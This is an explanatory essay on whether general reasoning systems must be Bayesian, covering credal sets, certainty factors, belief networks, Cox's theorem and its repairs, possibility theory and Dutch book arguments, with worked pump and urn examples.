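# Whether general reasoning systems must adopt a particular theory of probability

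## What would it mean for a reasoning system to adopt a theory of probability?

A general reasoning system is a person, program or machine that can draw conclusions and make decisions about any subject, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. It rarely has complete information, so it needs a way to handle uncertainty. In the best-known approach, called Bayesian, the system assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1, keeps those numbers consistent with the laws of probability, and revises them by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence.

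Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a general reasoner has to follow the Bayesian method. Some regard every departure from it as an error. Others think a set of probability functions represents ignorance better than a single function does, or would measure evidence on a different scale. A few doubt that a capable system needs any explicit measure of uncertainty. Often they are answering different questions. One can consistently believe that an ideally rational being would have a probability for everything and that trying to program those probabilities into a machine would waste an engineer's time.

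### Probabilities and how they change

Take the set Ω of all the ways the world could be, and treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. A probability function p gives each proposition a number under two conditions:

- p(∅) = 0, p(Ω) = 1, and every other proposition gets a number between these;
- if X and Y cannot both be true, p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y).

When the number measures how strongly a reasoner believes something, philosophers call it a credence. The conditional probability of X given E is the share of E's probability that falls on worlds where X is also true: p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E), provided p(E) is above zero. A line of algebra then gives Bayes' rule:

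p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E)

Suppose a program monitors the pumps in a factory. One pump in ten has a fault. A warning light comes on for 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 pumps, the light comes on for 80 faulty ones and 180 sound ones. When the light comes on, the probability of a fault therefore rises from 0.1 to 80/260, or about 0.31.

The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 9. The light is four times as likely to come on if the pump is faulty as if it is sound. Multiplying the odds by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, gives 4 to 9, which is again a probability of 0.31.

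Bayes' rule is an undisputed theorem about any function that satisfies the two conditions. People disagree about whether a reasoner should have such a function at all, and whether the reasoner should move from 0.1 to 0.31 because the theorem relates those two numbers.

### The parts of "Bayesian"

The word "Bayesian" usually covers several commitments. Probabilism is the claim that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. Conditionalization is the rule that a reasoner who learns E and nothing more replaces p(X) with its old p(X | E). Precision means that the reasoner starts from one probability function, its prior, and has exactly one at every later moment. Finally, the reasoner chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

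A system can easily adopt some parts of a theory of probability without the others. A pump monitor that resets its credence in a fault to 0.1 every midnight, whether or not the warning light came on that day, can satisfy the axioms at every moment and still violate conditionalization. A monitor can also hold many probability functions and conditionalize each of them. Or it can correctly compute a 0.31 probability of a fault when the light comes on, then ignore that number because its builders designed it to guard against the worst case. If stopping a pump costs 10 and running a faulty one costs 50, the expected-utility rule would instead have the monitor keep the pump running while the light is off and stop it when the light comes on, since the expected cost of running it is then 0.31 × 50, or about 15.5.

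An argument for one part of a theory of probability need not support the others. Suppose somebody proves that a reasoner whose credences break the probability axioms will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. That is a reason to accept probabilism, but it does not help choose a prior. A monitor that starts at 0.5 and sees the light will end at 0.8, and it satisfies the axioms and conditionalizes just as faithfully as the one that ends at 0.31. Precise Bayesianism is a convenient name for probabilism and conditionalization with one credence function per reasoner. It does not specify a rule for action.

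### When one number seems too many

In an example the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the proportion of black balls could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, which leaves open what probability to assign to drawing black.

A precise Bayesian must assign black a single probability, and if nothing distinguishes black from yellow, the natural choice is 1/3. But then black gets the same probability as red, although the reasoner knows how many balls are red and doesn't know how many are black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents the alternative of representing the reasoner by a set of probability functions, called a credal set. The set can have one member for each possible number k of black balls from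 0 to 60, with that member giving black the probability k/90. The probability of black then ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, and these endpoints are its lower and upper probabilities. For red, the lower and upper probabilities are both 1/3.

The interval summarises the set but loses information. The probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the probability of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3 in every member of the set, because raising one colour's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. The two intervals alone are not enough to work this out.

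The reasoner updates by conditionalizing each function in the set separately. If it learns only that the ball is not yellow, each function's probability of red becomes 30/(30 + k), which ranges from 1/3 to 1 across the set. A precise reasoner who began with 1/3 for each colour moves to 1/2 for red.

Precise and imprecise theorists agree that real reasoners fall short of exact credences, but they disagree about why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, precise theorists blame limited computing power and limited insight into one's own beliefs, while imprecise theorists hold that even a reasoner without those limits may lack exact credences if its evidence is poor. A machine should therefore be able to reach exact credences with a faster computer if the precise view is right, but only with better evidence if the imprecise view is right. Imprecise theorists also disagree about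 whether imprecision is obligatory or merely allowed when evidence is poor. The philosopher Mark Kaplan thinks it is obligatory, and says that someone who has an exact number for every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due".

### What "must" could mean

"A general reasoner must be Bayesian" may be a claim about rationality. A reasoner can break the Bayesian rules and perhaps do quite well, but on this reading it is making a mistake, as someone with contradictory beliefs is. Such a claim has to be settled by argument, because showing that people or machines often violate the rules would not refute it.

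The claim may instead be descriptive, that some probability function and some set of values will reproduce the choices of any successful system. Observations can test this claim, and the standard test is Ellsberg's urn. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No expected-utility maximizer with a single probability function chooses that way. The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires the opposite, because yellow appears in both bets and cancels out. It is less certain how much this proves about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern is rarer than its reputation suggests. It also cites a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people who choose this way suspect the person offering the bet of rigging the odds, which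 a model with a single probability function can accommodate.

Even where a probabilistic description fits a system, it may reveal little about how the system works. Suppose a pump controller is just a switch that stops the pump when a light is on. It behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the probabilities and costs above, but also like any other Bayesian with those costs whose credence in a fault is above 0.2 when the light is on and below 0.2 when it is off, since 0.2 is the point where the two costs balance. Such a description is an as-if representation, and there is no fact about which of those credences the switch really has.

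Someone might also mean that training or competition pushes systems towards Bayesian behaviour, whether or not anyone intends it. This causal claim about learning algorithms, markets or natural selection depends on how strong the pressure is and what it rewards. A flaw that never puts a system at a disadvantage can persist indefinitely, so even a sound argument that rationality requires Bayesian behaviour would not establish the causal claim.

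An engineer is likely to read "must adopt a theory of probability" as a design requirement, meaning that a system designed without probabilities will not be capable of general reasoning. This is the easiest version of the claim to refute, since one capable system designed without them would be enough. It also has the most direct consequences for what people build.

### Where a theory can sit

"Adopt" is as slippery as "must", because probability can enter a system in several places.

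| Place | What it would look like in the pump monitor |
|---|---|
| Stored beliefs | A memory location holds 0.1 and changes to 0.31 when the light comes on; the program reads it before acting |
| Learning rule | After each inspection the program conditionalizes its estimate of how often faulty pumps show the light |
| Training objective | Engineers adjust a neural network until its outputs score well under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities |
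| Decision layer | A last step weighs the costs of 10 and 50 by whatever probability reaches it, from any source |
| Designer's analysis | An engineer does the calculation on paper, then installs the switch |

A monitor like the one in the top row has an explicit belief state, a part that represents its uncertainty, which the rest of the system updates and consults. The network trained on accurate probabilities might develop something similar internally, or it might produce good outputs by a method that does not resemble Bayes' rule. Its training objective does not determine which. The switch does not represent probabilities at all, although probability theory explains why it works well.

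Designers make an architectural commitment when they fix a system's treatment of uncertainty in advance. A system may also learn how to handle uncertainty, or use a method for only a single task, like a statistician who uses Bayesian methods for one problem and other methods for the next.

That statistician could be a weak Bayesian, someone who thinks the Bayesian machinery is very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. A strong Bayesian thinks it is the only correct way to do inductive inference of any kind, and that other methods succeed only as far as they approximate it. *Against strong bayesianism* (Ngo, 2020) quotes this distinction from another writer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a strong Bayesian claim, that Bayesian theory will explain the successes and failures of whatever approximation one uses. Ngo objects that the ideal Bayesian reasoner does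 something different in kind from thinking.

Strong Bayesianism is a bold thesis about rationality and explanation, but it does not require any particular design. A strong Bayesian can build the switch, or a neural network, and say that it works because it approximates the Bayesian answer. Likewise, an engineer with no opinion about the nature of inference can fill a program with explicit probabilities simply because they work.

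### How AI has faced the choice before

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) proposed programs that would reason about the world in formal logic. They accepted that such a program would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they resisted attaching a probability to every sentence. They did not see how to assign a number to a statement containing "all" or "some" so that it matched people's actual conviction, and they argued that the information needed to assign the numbers was not ordinarily available.

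McCarthy and Hayes suggested adding operators meaning "normally" and "probably", though they warned that the idea might prove useless. If a person looks up a number and dials it, a conversation normally follows. It may not if somebody has torn out the page or the telephone system is down, and nobody can list every such exception in advance. With these operators, a program could conclude that the conversation would probably take place unless it had a statement to the contrary.

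MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections, used numbers to represent uncertainty. Its developers recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they turned first to Bayes' rule and only gradually stopped interpreting their numbers purely as probabilities. Many AI researchers at the time distrusted existing Bayesian diagnostic programs. Those programs assumed, often falsely, that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that symptoms were independent of one another given the disease.

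MYCIN instead used certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1 that express how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (posted online in 2016) explains them with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Dr Watson, a known practical joker, telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. His report supports that hypothesis with a factor of 0.5, and the same report from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons supports it with a factor of 0.9. To combine two positive factors, the model adds them and subtracts their product, which here gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95.

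Heckerman showed in 1986 that the rule follows exactly from Bayes' theorem if a positive factor is read as (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio. Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2 and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, giving 20, so the combined factor is 19/20, or 0.95. The developers had wanted to avoid the independence assumptions of the older programs but had introduced their own without noticing. With more than two competing hypotheses, the new assumptions were even harder to satisfy than the ones they replaced.

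Certainty factors fail when two pieces of evidence share a source. If a second warning light on the pump is wired to the same sensor, it adds no evidence. Yet each light has a ratio of 4, and so a factor of 0.75, and MYCIN's rule combines them into about 0.94, a ratio of 16. That would raise the probability of a fault to 0.64, when the correct answer is still 0.31. Certainty factors also fail when one effect has two possible causes. If Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can set off his alarm, he should become more confident that the alarm sounded and less confident that a burglar was there. But the rule "if alarm, then burglary" can only raise his confidence in a burglary.

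This counts heavily against certainty factors and any scheme that treats each rule as a self-contained adjustment to belief, but it has no bearing on credal sets.

Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) went much further and declared that "probability is all that is needed". He thought the rival systems were "at best unnecessary", and traced them to the mistaken idea that a probability has to be an observed frequency. If a probability instead measures belief given some evidence, a program can assign one to an event that has never happened. Where the numbers are missing, he recommended maximum entropy, a rule that spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. This was in effect a reply to McCarthy and Hayes's second worry, and also to the urn example, where the rule gives black a probability of 1/3.

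Cheeseman anticipated the objection that assigning a precise probability implies knowledge nobody has. He compared an ordinary die with one that is loaded towards an unknown face. The probability of a six on the next throw is 1/6 for both, he argued, but a run of sixes should change the probability only for the loaded die. This reply works well for learning, but less well for someone who has to bet only on the next throw, because a reasoner who maximizes expected utility would treat the two dice identically. Cheeseman also said he would use "Bayesian" and "probabilistic" interchangeably, which makes it easy to miss that a case for probability as a measure of belief is not yet a case for one precise prior.

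The statistician Dennis Lindley took the same side. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he challenged the inventors of alternatives to name anything that probability could not do better. This view had opponents, including Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. The programme of a 1985 meeting on uncertainty in AI, which ML Anthology reproduces, lists his talk on whether probability theory is sufficient for AI, subtitled "A Negative View".

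A more compact way to store probabilities changed the practice of the field. Pearl (1986) noted in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* that a complete table for n yes-or-no propositions has 2ⁿ entries, more than a billion for 30 propositions. His remedy was the belief network, or Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow runs to each proposition from those that directly influence it. The program stores only the probability of each proposition given its direct influences. Holmes's case has six propositions: burglary, earthquake, alarm, the two telephone calls and the newscast. The network needs 12 numbers for this case, compared with 63 independent numbers for the full table (64 entries that must sum to 1).

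The network also handles the earthquake correctly, without needing a special rule. Suppose that burglary and earthquake are independent, each with a probability of 0.1, and that the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them occurs. The probability of an alarm is then 0.19, and hearing it raises the probability of a burglary to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Learning that there was an earthquake lowers it back to 0.1.

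Pearl meant the network to be a computing architecture as well as a notation, so the commitment to probability was built into how the system worked. Each node could pass messages to its neighbours, and where no two nodes had more than one path between them, these local exchanges would bring every belief into line with the axioms. *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) describes a general trade-off between systems that combine uncertainties rule by rule, which are convenient to compute with but "semantically sloppy", and systems that attach uncertainty to possible states of the world, which are clear in meaning but clumsy to run. Pearl noted that using probabilities does not by itself make a system's meaning clear. PROSPECTOR, a program from the 1970s, had combined probabilities rule by rule, much as MYCIN combined its factors.

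Edward Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors, came to accept much of this. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that belief networks overcame many of the older method's limitations and were a promising basis for practical expert systems. Their conclusion is strong evidence about diagnosis, where someone can list the diseases and symptoms beforehand. But a general reasoner has no such list, and McCarthy and Hayes's worry about "all" and "some" remained unresolved. In a network like Holmes's, "every alarm in the street is faulty" has no probability until someone adds a node for it.

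## Does consistent reasoning require probabilities?

Engineers adopted belief networks because they worked well on diagnosis and similar problems. The physicist Richard Cox had already argued, in 1946, that any sensible way of grading plausibility must follow the laws of probability. He derived those laws from a few conditions that such a method ought to meet, without mentioning frequencies or bets. Cheeseman later called Cox's theorem the "strongest argument" for standard Bayesian probability. Another physicist, E. T. Jaynes, based a textbook on the theorem, in which an imaginary robot reasons by Cox's rules.

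### From plausibility to probability

Write pl(A | K) for the plausibility of a proposition A to a reasoner whose information is K. Cox's argument has three main premises:

- pl(A | K) is a real number.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. Some function S turns one into the other.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Some function F combines these two numbers.

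The last premise uses the plausibility of B given A because the plausibility of B alone is not enough. Suppose the claims "the pump is humming" and "the pump is switched off" are equally plausible. The pump may well be running and humming, but it cannot be running and switched off.

Probabilities meet these conditions with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox assumed that S and F exist and are smooth, and then worked out what they have to be.

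Take three propositions: the pump is faulty (A), the fault is in the motor (B), and the motor has a worn bearing (C). Let x be the plausibility of A, y the plausibility of B given A, and z the plausibility of C given both. A reasoner can first join A and B, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C. Or it can first join B and C on the supposition that A is true, which gives F(y, z), and then combine that with x. Both routes lead to the same proposition, "A and B and C", so they have to give the same number:

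F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Mathematicians call a function with this property associative. If F is also continuous and strictly increasing, so that raising either input always raises the output, then some change of scale g turns F into multiplication: g(F(x, y)) = g(x) × g(y). For example, a program might score certainty as 0 and everything else as a negative number, and add scores to evaluate a conjunction. If one proposition scores −1 and a second scores −1 given the first, their joint score is −2. Replacing each score s by 2^s turns this sum into the product 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the program's scores are probabilities written as logarithms.

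Negating a proposition twice brings back the original, so the negation rule S must satisfy S(S(x)) = x. Applying the rules for "not" and "and" to the same compound propositions gives a second equation, whose solutions have the form S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m) for some positive number m. Raising every plausibility to the power m gives a scale p on which the product rule for conjunctions still holds and p(not A) = 1 − p(A).

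Additivity now follows in two steps. If A and B cannot both be true, then for someone who knows "A or B", B is the negation of A, so p(A | A or B) + p(B | A or B) = 1. Multiplying by p(A or B) gives p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B).

Cox therefore concludes that plausibilities are probabilities, up to a change of scale. This supports probabilism. It also supports conditionalization if pl(B | A) means the plausibility that B will have once the reasoner learns A. If it only means the plausibility that the reasoner now gives B on the supposition that A is true, conditionalization needs a separate argument. The theorem doesn't determine the prior on either reading.

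### A gap in the proof

The argument for associativity covers only those values of x, y and z that some chain of propositions has. The next step, from associativity to multiplication, needs the equation to hold for all values. A reasoner with finitely many propositions has only finitely many such chains, so the step can fail. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999, posted online in 2011) describes a finite reasoner that satisfies Cox's premises but whose plausibilities no change of scale can turn into probabilities.

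A lottery has twelve tickets in four batches of three. Each ticket has a weight, and its plausibility is its share of the total weight of the tickets still in play. The one exception is that when all three tickets in the last batch are in play, a tiny amount of weight, δ, moves from the first of them to the second. The plausibilities within each batch are as follows.

| Relative weights | First or second ticket, given all three | First, given first or second | First, given all three |
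|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F has to combine the two middle numbers into the one on the right. F can combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in two ways. Combining 11/19 and 5/11 first gives 5/19, which combines with 3/5 to give (3 − δ)/19. Combining 5/11 and 3/5 first gives 3/11, and 11/19 combined with 3/11 gives 3/19. The results differ, so F is not associative.

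Cox's derivation does not work here, because no chain of propositions in this lottery has the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in that order. The premises still hold. For any given information, the plausibilities add up to 1, so S(x) = 1 − x works, and Halpern proves that an infinitely differentiable, increasing F fits every judgement the reasoner makes.

This reasoner has a flaw. When any ticket in the last batch could still win, the plausibility that the first ticket wins is (3 − δ)/5 of the plausibility that the first or second wins. If the reasoner then learns that the winner is one of those two, it gives the first ticket a plausibility of exactly 3/5. A bookmaker might be able to exploit the mismatch, but that would be a betting argument, which Cox had hoped to avoid.

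Halpern conjectured that the functions satisfying Cox's assumptions are all close to probabilities in some sense, and he concluded that the counterexample implies "not much" for the use of probability. But it does mean that Cox's premises need to be supplemented.

### Repairs

Cox had noticed that he needed associativity for all numbers, and he assumed it. Halpern at first accused him of overlooking this, but withdrew the charge in a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. The repair works for a finite reasoner, but it also requires the equations for S to hold for all numbers, and one of those equations has little intuitive appeal. Someone interested only in the lottery has no obvious reason to care what F and S do with numbers that never come up in it.

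The mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 using a different assumption, called density. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, the reasoner must have a chain of propositions whose plausibilities come arbitrarily close to those numbers, which requires infinitely many propositions. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that a theorem with this assumption does not even apply to rolling a pair of dice.

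Less demanding assumptions can provide the same richness. One approach adds an endless supply of fair coins to the domain and asks the reasoner about their tosses as well. Another requires the same F and S in every domain, each of which may be finite, so that chains missing from one domain appear in another. Terenin and Draper's own version requires that any system of plausibilities extend consistently to repetitions of the same experiment. It also includes a continuity axiom, which says that as a proposition widens step by step towards A, its plausibility rises towards that of A. In *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, Grillo (2026) has begun to work out what repetition means where propositions do not obey classical logic, as in quantum mechanics, aiming for a version of Cox's approach.

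These assumptions about the domain are fairly reasonable for a machine that is supposed to reason about anything. Anybody can ask it about ten coin tosses along with whatever else it is considering, and it would be strange for it to combine plausibilities by one rule for coins and another for pumps. The assumptions are harder to justify for a diagnostic program with a fixed list of diseases. Nobody will ever ask it about coins, and how it would judge them is a poor reason to change its judgements about diseases.

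The repaired versions of the theorem make a more questionable assumption about how fine the scale of plausibility is. Halpern notes that every version he knows of excludes a scale with finitely many grades. If F is strictly increasing, then two heads in a row must be less plausible than one, three less plausible than two, and so on without end. A computer that stores probabilities as ordinary 64-bit numbers can't keep making these distinctions after about 1,075 heads, when the number rounds to zero. One can reasonably call the computer an approximation to a reasoner that satisfies the premises, but the theorem then describes only that ideal reasoner, and one needs a separate argument that the computer should approximate it. The problem is worse for a program that uses five grades from "impossible" to "certain", because its departure from the premises is too large to dismiss as a rounding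 error.

Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, assume neither smoothness nor associativity. They treat plausibility as a kind of estimate, and estimates should scale with their units, just as a length estimated in centimetres is 100 times the same estimate in metres. In the present notation, F(x, cy) = c × F(x, y). Then F(x, y) = y × F(x, 1), and F(x, 1) = x because conjoining something certain changes nothing, so F must be multiplication. This rules out Halpern's example. However, the result depends almost entirely on the scaling rule, which is a strong assumption about a scale that was only supposed to grade plausibility. The program that adds negative scores violates the rule, even though it differs from a probabilist only in notation.

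### What the premises leave out

None of these repairs weakens the premise that each proposition's plausibility is a single real number, which advocates of credal sets reject. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black runs from 0 to 2/3. Using only the lower probability as the plausibility does not fit this into Cox's framework, because no function S can then give the plausibility of a negation from that of the original proposition. The lower probability is 0 for black and 1/3 for "not black", but for blue, a colour the urn does not contain, it is also 0, and for "not blue" it is 1.

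A low number can express disbelief, as with the blue ball, or ignorance, as with the black one. The philosopher John Norton treats this distinction as central. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, he argues that under the negation premise, low numbers can only mean disbelief. He borrows an example from Glenn Shafer, one of the founders of a rival theory of evidence. Nobody has any evidence about whether there is life in orbit around Sirius. A low probability for life requires a high probability for no life, which nobody has grounds for. Assigning one half to each looks neutral, but this can't be done when there are three or more possibilities. Norton also objects to the premise about conjunctions, which he calls "alien and arbitrary" to anyone who does not already think of belief as probability.

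Representing plausibility with real numbers also makes every proposition comparable with every other. Norton cites two propositions from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, that Mexico City's population would exceed 20 million by 1994 and that the first card drawn from an old and probably incomplete pack would be a heart. It is not obvious that one must be more plausible than the other, or that they must be equally plausible. Jaynes dismissed this worry, comparing the reasoner to a mineralogist who classifies rocks by several properties but can still trade one off against another to get a single scale. The analogy shows that a single scale is possible, but Cox's argument requires more than that. As Halpern notes, Jaynes admitted in an appendix that a theory in which some plausibilities are not comparable might be a reasonable alternative.

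The requirement of strict increase excludes a different set of theories. The simplest rule for "A and B" is to take the smaller of the two plausibilities. This rule fails Cox's conditions because raising the larger plausibility does not change the result. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who developed possibility theory, constructed an example with S(x) = 1 − x and F equal to the minimum, and no change of scale turns it into a probability function.

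Possibility theory gives each state of the world a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1. As *The Geometry of Knowing* (Jah, 2026) sets out, a proposition is as possible as its most possible state, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. Suppose a worn bearing has possibility 1 as the cause of a pump's failure, a blocked inlet 0.7 and bad wiring 0.2. "Inlet or wiring" then has possibility 0.7, and the necessity of a worn bearing is 0.3. In the version of the theory that uses only the order of the degrees, the possibility of "A and B" is the smaller of the possibility of A and the possibility of B given A.

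The theory breaks the negation premise too. "Bearing" and "bearing or inlet" both have possibility 1, but their negations have 0.7 and 0.2.

A reasoner that combines plausibilities by taking the minimum will not notice when small risks accumulate. Ten independent claims with a plausibility of 0.9 each have a joint plausibility of 0.9 under the minimum, but only about 0.35 under multiplication. But the minimum depends only on the order of the values, so it also works on a scale of five verbal grades, where multiplication makes no sense. Jah is interested in detecting ignorance. In a simulated two-day orbit-tracking problem with an unexpected manoeuvre, his possibilistic filter and a standard probabilistic one both ended with errors of about one metre, but only the possibilistic filter kept signalling that something had gone wrong. Jah designed the possibilistic filter himself and tested it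 here in only one scenario.

Norton represents complete ignorance with only three values. Propositions that are certainly true get the highest, those that are certainly false get the lowest, and all others get the same middle value. In one of his arguments for this, a scribe writes a sentence on a slip of paper and folds it. Someone who has no idea what the sentence is then learns that the scribe wrote its negation by mistake. Their belief in what is on the paper should not change, so A and "not A" should have the same value, whatever A is.

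With 1, 1/2 and 0 as the three values, this state also has an S, which is 1 − x, and an F, which is the minimum. Even Terenin and Draper's axioms, read literally, allow it for a pair of dice, since repeating the experiment reproduces the same pattern. They exclude it in their proof only by interpreting the continuity axiom to mean that plausibility strictly rises as a proposition covers more cases. A person in complete ignorance has no reason to accept this interpretation.

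This state may correctly describe a lack of evidence, but it is a very poor starting point for learning. If conditional plausibilities also stay at 1/2 until evidence settles a question, then a machine that has seen a thousand faulty pumps in a row still assigns 1/2 to the next one being faulty.

In *Probability Disassembled*, Norton (2007) denies that there is any universal logic of induction and recommends choosing the parts of the probability calculus that suit the problem. He has in mind physical systems whose laws determine which futures are possible but give no probabilities for them. Anyone who calls one of those futures twice as probable as another claims to know more than the laws provide.

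### Which probabilities?

In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that even if Cox's premises are all correct, very little follows about how to build a reasoning system. He objects that the theorem establishes only that some probabilistic model fits a consistent reasoner. For k propositions, such a model can need up to 2^k − 1 independent numbers, and almost all possible models need that many. Belief networks need far fewer only where their independence assumptions hold, and Cox's argument does not imply that they will.

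The axioms also leave many probabilities undetermined. Six pieces of evidence can be combined in 64 ways, counting the case of no evidence. A hypothesis can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1 given each combination, regardless of its probabilities given the others, without breaking an axiom.

Davis illustrates the gap between consistent and useful models with a hiring exam. Applicants answer ten questions, and five correct answers are enough to pass. The company hires 90% of those who pass and rejects 90% of those who fail, and four people write programs to predict its decisions:

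- Alice's program predicts a job offer for anyone who scores at least 5. It is right 90% of the time.
- Bob builds a belief network with an arrow from each question to the decision. It needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each pattern of right and wrong answers, and Davis estimates that Bob will need about a million cases to learn them.
- Carol adds hidden variables between the questions and the decision. Her network needs only 84 numbers but is harder to train.
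- Doug takes Alice's rule and attaches a probability of 0.9 to it.

The example shows that the theorem could not have helped Bob find Doug's model. It does not show that probability is unsuitable for the problem, since Doug's model is both probabilistic and compact. The useful knowledge is that only the total score matters, and Alice knew that without using any probabilities.

His other example concerns the choice of prior. An experimenter shows people photographs of Roman Catholic priests, all men, and asks how likely it is that every priest in the world is male. Davis supposes that there are 400,000 priests and that the subjects don't already know the answer. If their prior spreads probability evenly over all proportions of men, they will learn far too slowly. After 1,000 photographs, they will assign a probability of only 0.0025 to all priests being male, because a few exceptions are hard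 to rule out. If 100 of the priests were women, 1,000 random photographs would still show only men about 78% of the time.

Davis therefore puts a probability of 0.1 on "all male", 0.1 on "all female", and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over the proportions in between. After k photographs of men, the probability that all priests are male is very nearly

0.1(k + 1) / [0.1(k + 1) + 0.8]

This gives 0.2 after one photograph, 0.33 after three and 0.6 after eleven. People probably generalize faster than that, as Davis says, but the values rise with more photographs, as they should.

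Now the experimenter shows photographs of babies born in Brazil last year, all boys. The sensible prior treats each baby as an independent coin toss, so even a thousand boys in a row would not change the probability that the next baby is a boy. A reasoner who used this prior for priests could not learn that they are all men without checking every one. A reasoner who used the priests' prior for babies would think after eleven photographs that Brazil probably had no newborn girls. Both results are absurd, but Cox's theorem is equally compatible with either prior. Davis thinks that either mistake would be far more irrational, in the ordinary sense, than the well-known error of judging "A and B" more likely than A.

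Even bizarre answers can be consistent. A subject might put the probability that all priests are male at 0.1, raise it to 0.9 after seeing one photograph, keep it there after two, and return it to 0.1 after three. He may believe that the experimenter shows only pictures of men, and almost always shows exactly two if all priests are male and none if they are not. He allows a 1.23% chance, in either case, that the experimenter will show more than two. Bayes' rule then produces his answers, but we learn nothing about him from this model beyond what we already knew from those answers.

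Defenders of Cox can accept all of this. Dupré and Tipler say they aim to derive the rules by which logic and common sense constrain reasoning from limited information, which is different from supplying the information. Terenin and Draper claim to have removed only uncertainty about which system of reasoning to use, not uncertainty about which model is right. Deductive logic doesn't tell anyone which premises to believe either, and people don't usually count that against it. Davis himself concedes that an engineer with a well-grounded probabilistic model will generally do better by applying the laws of probability to its numbers than by manipulating them in some other way.

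The reply is good, but it gives up most of what an engineer might have meant by "must". If a system already grades every proposition by a single number, on a fine enough scale, Cox's theorem is a strong reason to make those numbers behave like probabilities, but it isn't a reason to build such a system. Alice's program doesn't grade propositions, so it breaks none of Cox's premises about how the grades should fit together.

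## Does avoiding sure loss and needless error require a single probability function?

Cox's theorem applies only to a reasoner that already grades propositions by number. Four other arguments start from what a system does, such as setting prices, issuing forecasts or choosing between actions. They aim to show that a system will needlessly harm its own interests unless it acts as though it had a probability function. If they work, they apply even to a program like Alice's, which predicts job offers without grading anything. Each argument rests on a sound theorem, but getting from "some probabilities" to "one probability function" always requires an extra premise.

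### Prices for bets

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, independently in the 1920s and 1930s, proposed measuring belief by betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner's credence in A is the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket.

A system that pays 0.60 for a ticket on A and 0.60 for a ticket on not-A spends 1.20 on a pair that always pays 1, so it loses 0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the system instead priced each ticket at 0.40, a bookmaker could buy both for 0.80 and collect 1, and the system would again lose 0.20. Only prices that add up to 1 avoid a sure loss. De Finetti proved more generally that a reasoner's prices are immune to every Dutch book exactly when they obey the axioms of probability.

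The sure-loss argument assumes that the system will accept any combination of bets at its stated prices, and that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. It yields a single probability function only because it also assumes that the system buys and sells each bet at the same price. Currency dealers buy at a lower price than they sell, and this isn't generally considered irrational.

Suppose the system will buy a ticket on A for 0.30 or less and sell one for 0.60 or more. Selling a ticket on A for 0.60 has the same results as buying one on not-A for 0.40, since either trade gains 0.60 if A is false and loses 0.40 if A is true. If a bookmaker sells the system both tickets at these prices, the system pays 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 and receives 1, for a certain profit of 0.30. No combination of trades at these prices gives the system a certain loss.

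The statistician Peter Walley developed this idea in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In his terms, an uncertain reward's lower prevision is the highest price a reasoner will pay for it, and its upper prevision is the lowest price at which the reasoner will sell it. For a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, these are the lower and upper probabilities of A.

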